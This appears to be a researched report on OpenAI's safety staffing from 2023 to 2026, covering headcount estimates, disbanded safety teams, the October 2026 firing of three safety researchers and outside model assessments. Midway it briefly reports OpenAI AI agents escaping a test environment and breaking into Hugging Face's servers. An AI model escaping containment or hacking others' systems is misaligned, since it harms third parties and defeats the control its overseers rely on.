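Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, gave a total in May 2026. He was testifying at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and Hayden Field summarised his evidence for The Verge in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Kolter described these teams:

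- Safety Systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- Preparedness, which handles the company's framework for catastrophic risks
- an alignment team, which helps to train models to act in line with human values
- a model policy team, which writes the "model spec", OpenAI's description of how its models should behave
- several teams that carry out investigations

Kolter oversees this work for the board, so he was better placed to know the total than Kokotajlo had been in 2024. He also had some interest in giving a large number, because a big safety staff helps to answer Musk's claims against OpenAI. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders.

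The figure of 200 does not show whether OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from 30 to 16. Kolter's total includes new hires, while Kokotajlo counted how many of an original group of 30 remained. Kolter's total also covers much more than AGI safety. Someone who decides how ChatGPT should answer questions about medicines could be one of the 200 but would not have been one of Kokotajlo's 30. The total could therefore be 200 whether 14 of those 30 had left or none had. The alignment and Preparedness teams come closest to the work Kokotajlo had in mind, but Field gives no size for either.

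The broad total has probably grown since 2023, though more slowly than the company. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), so about 4 per cent of them worked on safety. In July 2023 Leike said the number was probably more than 100, counting everyone who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had 770 employees that November, so the share then was about 13 per cent or more. The comparison is rough because Leike counted people who used human feedback to make chatbots more helpful, and Kolter may not have.

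A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI neglected safety, since a company that hires 1,000 salespeople doesn't obviously need more alignment researchers. The share shows where OpenAI was spending its money better than it shows whether 200 safety staff were enough. OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, and would have needed about 355 safety staff by then to keep the same share.

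Other AI companies seem to have had similar proportions of safety staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate of their numbers. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her column, puts her count at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. Mentat adds that it is unclear which jobs she counted. It attributes about 200 of the 373 to OpenAI, which would leave about 173 for the other three companies together. OpenAI's proportion would then be slightly above the average, though a loose definition of safety work at one company could easily produce a difference of that size.

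Narrower definitions of safety staff give much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey of organisations in the field, lists 15 people in technical safety research at OpenAI. This is close to Kokotajlo's 16, but probably by coincidence, because the survey counts only teams working full time on technical research, which excludes governance staff like Kokotajlo, and doesn't distinguish old employees from new ones. It also estimates some team sizes from published research and acknowledges that its numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind might be too low.

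| Who counted | Date | People covered | Number at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | July 2023 | Superalignment team | About 20 |
| Leike | July 2023 | The same, plus everyone working on reinforcement learning from human feedback | Probably over 100 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2024 | Those left from about 30 AGI safety staff | About 16 |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | 2025 | Technical safety researchers | 15 |
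| Kolter | May 2026 | All safety teams | About 200 |

Published research is an indirect check on these counts. One analyst collected the titles and dates of 59 research posts on OpenAI's website from 2016 to 2025, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The analyst used a Gemini model to classify each title as safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to the results for each company. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

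If OpenAI's safety research had dried up after 2024, we would not expect that result. But 59 posts in ten years is about six a year, so two or three more or fewer would change the trend, and the method gives a minor update the same weight as a major paper. Commenters also pointed out that AI companies seldom publish research that would help rivals to build better models. If OpenAI became more secretive about its capabilities research, the safety share of its publications would rise even if nobody new was working on safety. (Anthropic's apparent fall may also be an error, since the analyst missed many posts on its separate alignment site.)

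### What happened to the specialist teams

A company could employ 200 safety staff and have none who work mainly on the dangers of future AGI. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and later closed or reorganised several other teams that had worked on long-term questions.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on the subject, left. Fortune reported that Brundage wrote in a post that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. This supports Kokotajlo's claim of a chilling effect, and Brundage was much friendlier to OpenAI than Kokotajlo was. He named Altman among the people who had commented on drafts of the post, and he directed his criticism at AI companies in general, which he thought would not necessarily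 give safety enough attention by default. He also expected to be more persuasive at a nonprofit, because people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from the industry.

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness at the 2026 trial. She described the OpenAI she had joined as "very research-focused" and testified that its push to market products had compromised its commitment to safety, as TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

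Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that building AGI takes a lot of money. According to the news site Tokenfeed, she also speculated that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own AI company, xAI. Her first concession helps OpenAI, because selling products is one way to pay for research. The comparison with xAI helps it less, because Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people, and OpenAI could do better than that while still doing less than it once had.

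Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness. This is consistent with what Kokotajlo said in 2024 about colleagues who had changed teams. The testimony does not show how much of the work had stopped.

The Mission Alignment team was a smaller loss. OpenAI set it up in September 2024 to promote the company's mission and disbanded it in February 2026, when it had seven members. Intelligibberish reports that the company reassigned the members and made their leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist". By August he had left that job. Since the team was not mainly a technical research group, closing it probably had little effect on the amount of AGI safety research at OpenAI.

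In July 2026 OpenAI made a much larger change. Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. Chen reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) that an executive in charge of both sets of teams would replace him.

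Some outside experts had favoured this kind of arrangement in 2024. The drawback is that one executive is now responsible for both safety and the research schedule, and has to weigh any safety delay against that schedule.

Later that month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI also disbanded Preparedness, one of the teams Kolter had listed in May. The news site The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told the site on 18 August, adding that the leaders of the work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by that date.

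Both sides accept that senior people in existing teams had taken charge of separate risks, so they disagree mostly about what counts as a team. Preparedness had probably ended if a team needs its own head and members who work mainly with each other, but it had survived if the people responsible only need to share a manager. The Next Web worried mainly that no single team could see all the risks together any more. OpenAI's reply partly addresses this, because Jain should be able to see them all.

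The reorganisation may not have changed Kolter's total, since nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI, so at least one senior person was still assigned to a central AGI safety question.

The timing nevertheless looked bad. In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Next Web also gave a reason not to read too much into the timing. In early August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed down its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company considered critical. The process for catching such dangers was therefore still working, whoever made that decision.

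### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October, OpenAI fired three researchers whose work fits the description of AGI safety. Tomek Korbak worked on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that the model is planning something harmful. Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment. Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

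OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not explain what each researcher had done, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

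The researchers were more specific. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, gave a separate account for each of them:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the organisation it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said elsewhere that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.
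- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He had coordinated with board members and top executives, and had taken sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. The IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

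Balesni also wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers deny ever giving confidential information to outsiders. Disappearing messages are a common privacy precaution, but they make it harder for either side to prove what the chats contained.

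OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and Balesni say the company was still writing the ones for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. If they are right, they could have acted in good faith and still done something OpenAI later forbade. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the firings were retaliation or ordinary discipline.

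### Evidence against a simple decline

The three dismissals are also evidence that OpenAI had been hiring. Wang had been an intern in 2019 and returned in 2025. The other two give no starting dates, but all three began work on a joint paper about chain-of-thought monitoring before they joined OpenAI, and it came out in July 2025. They probably all arrived after Kokotajlo gave his estimate, so his cohort count would have missed both their hiring and their departure.

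Korbak and colleagues also described a healthier company than Kokotajlo had. They wrote that until the week of their dismissal, employees could disagree openly and raise safety concerns, and that OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent experts. They had a reason to praise this culture, because they were trying to persuade the company to preserve it, but OpenAI had just fired them, so they had little reason to flatter it. Their account may be compatible with the earlier complaints, because Kokotajlo and Brundage objected to limits on publishing, and a company can restrict publication while allowing open disagreement internally.

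Concern about AGI had also spread well beyond the safety teams. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition on the pace of AI development. That is nearly 9 per cent of the company's workforce in March, though the workforce had probably grown by the time they signed. Even if all 200 safety staff in Kolter's total signed, about 194 signatures came from people in other jobs. The petition had more than 1,000 supporters across the industry, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026).

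Some of these employees influenced OpenAI's decisions. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had publicly criticised. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed an independent auditing bill in California two years after opposing SB 1047. An OpenAI spokesperson said the progress of its own technology ultimately drove its policy. Curi attributes the employees' influence to companies' need to keep top researchers, who are scarce, but not all of those researchers work on safety.

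Staff had less success on testing. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that the House Democrats described this exchange in their October letter, citing the New York Times. In this case, OpenAI had people who saw the problem in time, and more staff would not have helped unless executives were willing to listen.

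OpenAI has since begun to bring in outside researchers. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These assessors may do some of the work that AGI safety staff once did, but they are not OpenAI employees, so neither a headcount nor a cohort count would include them.
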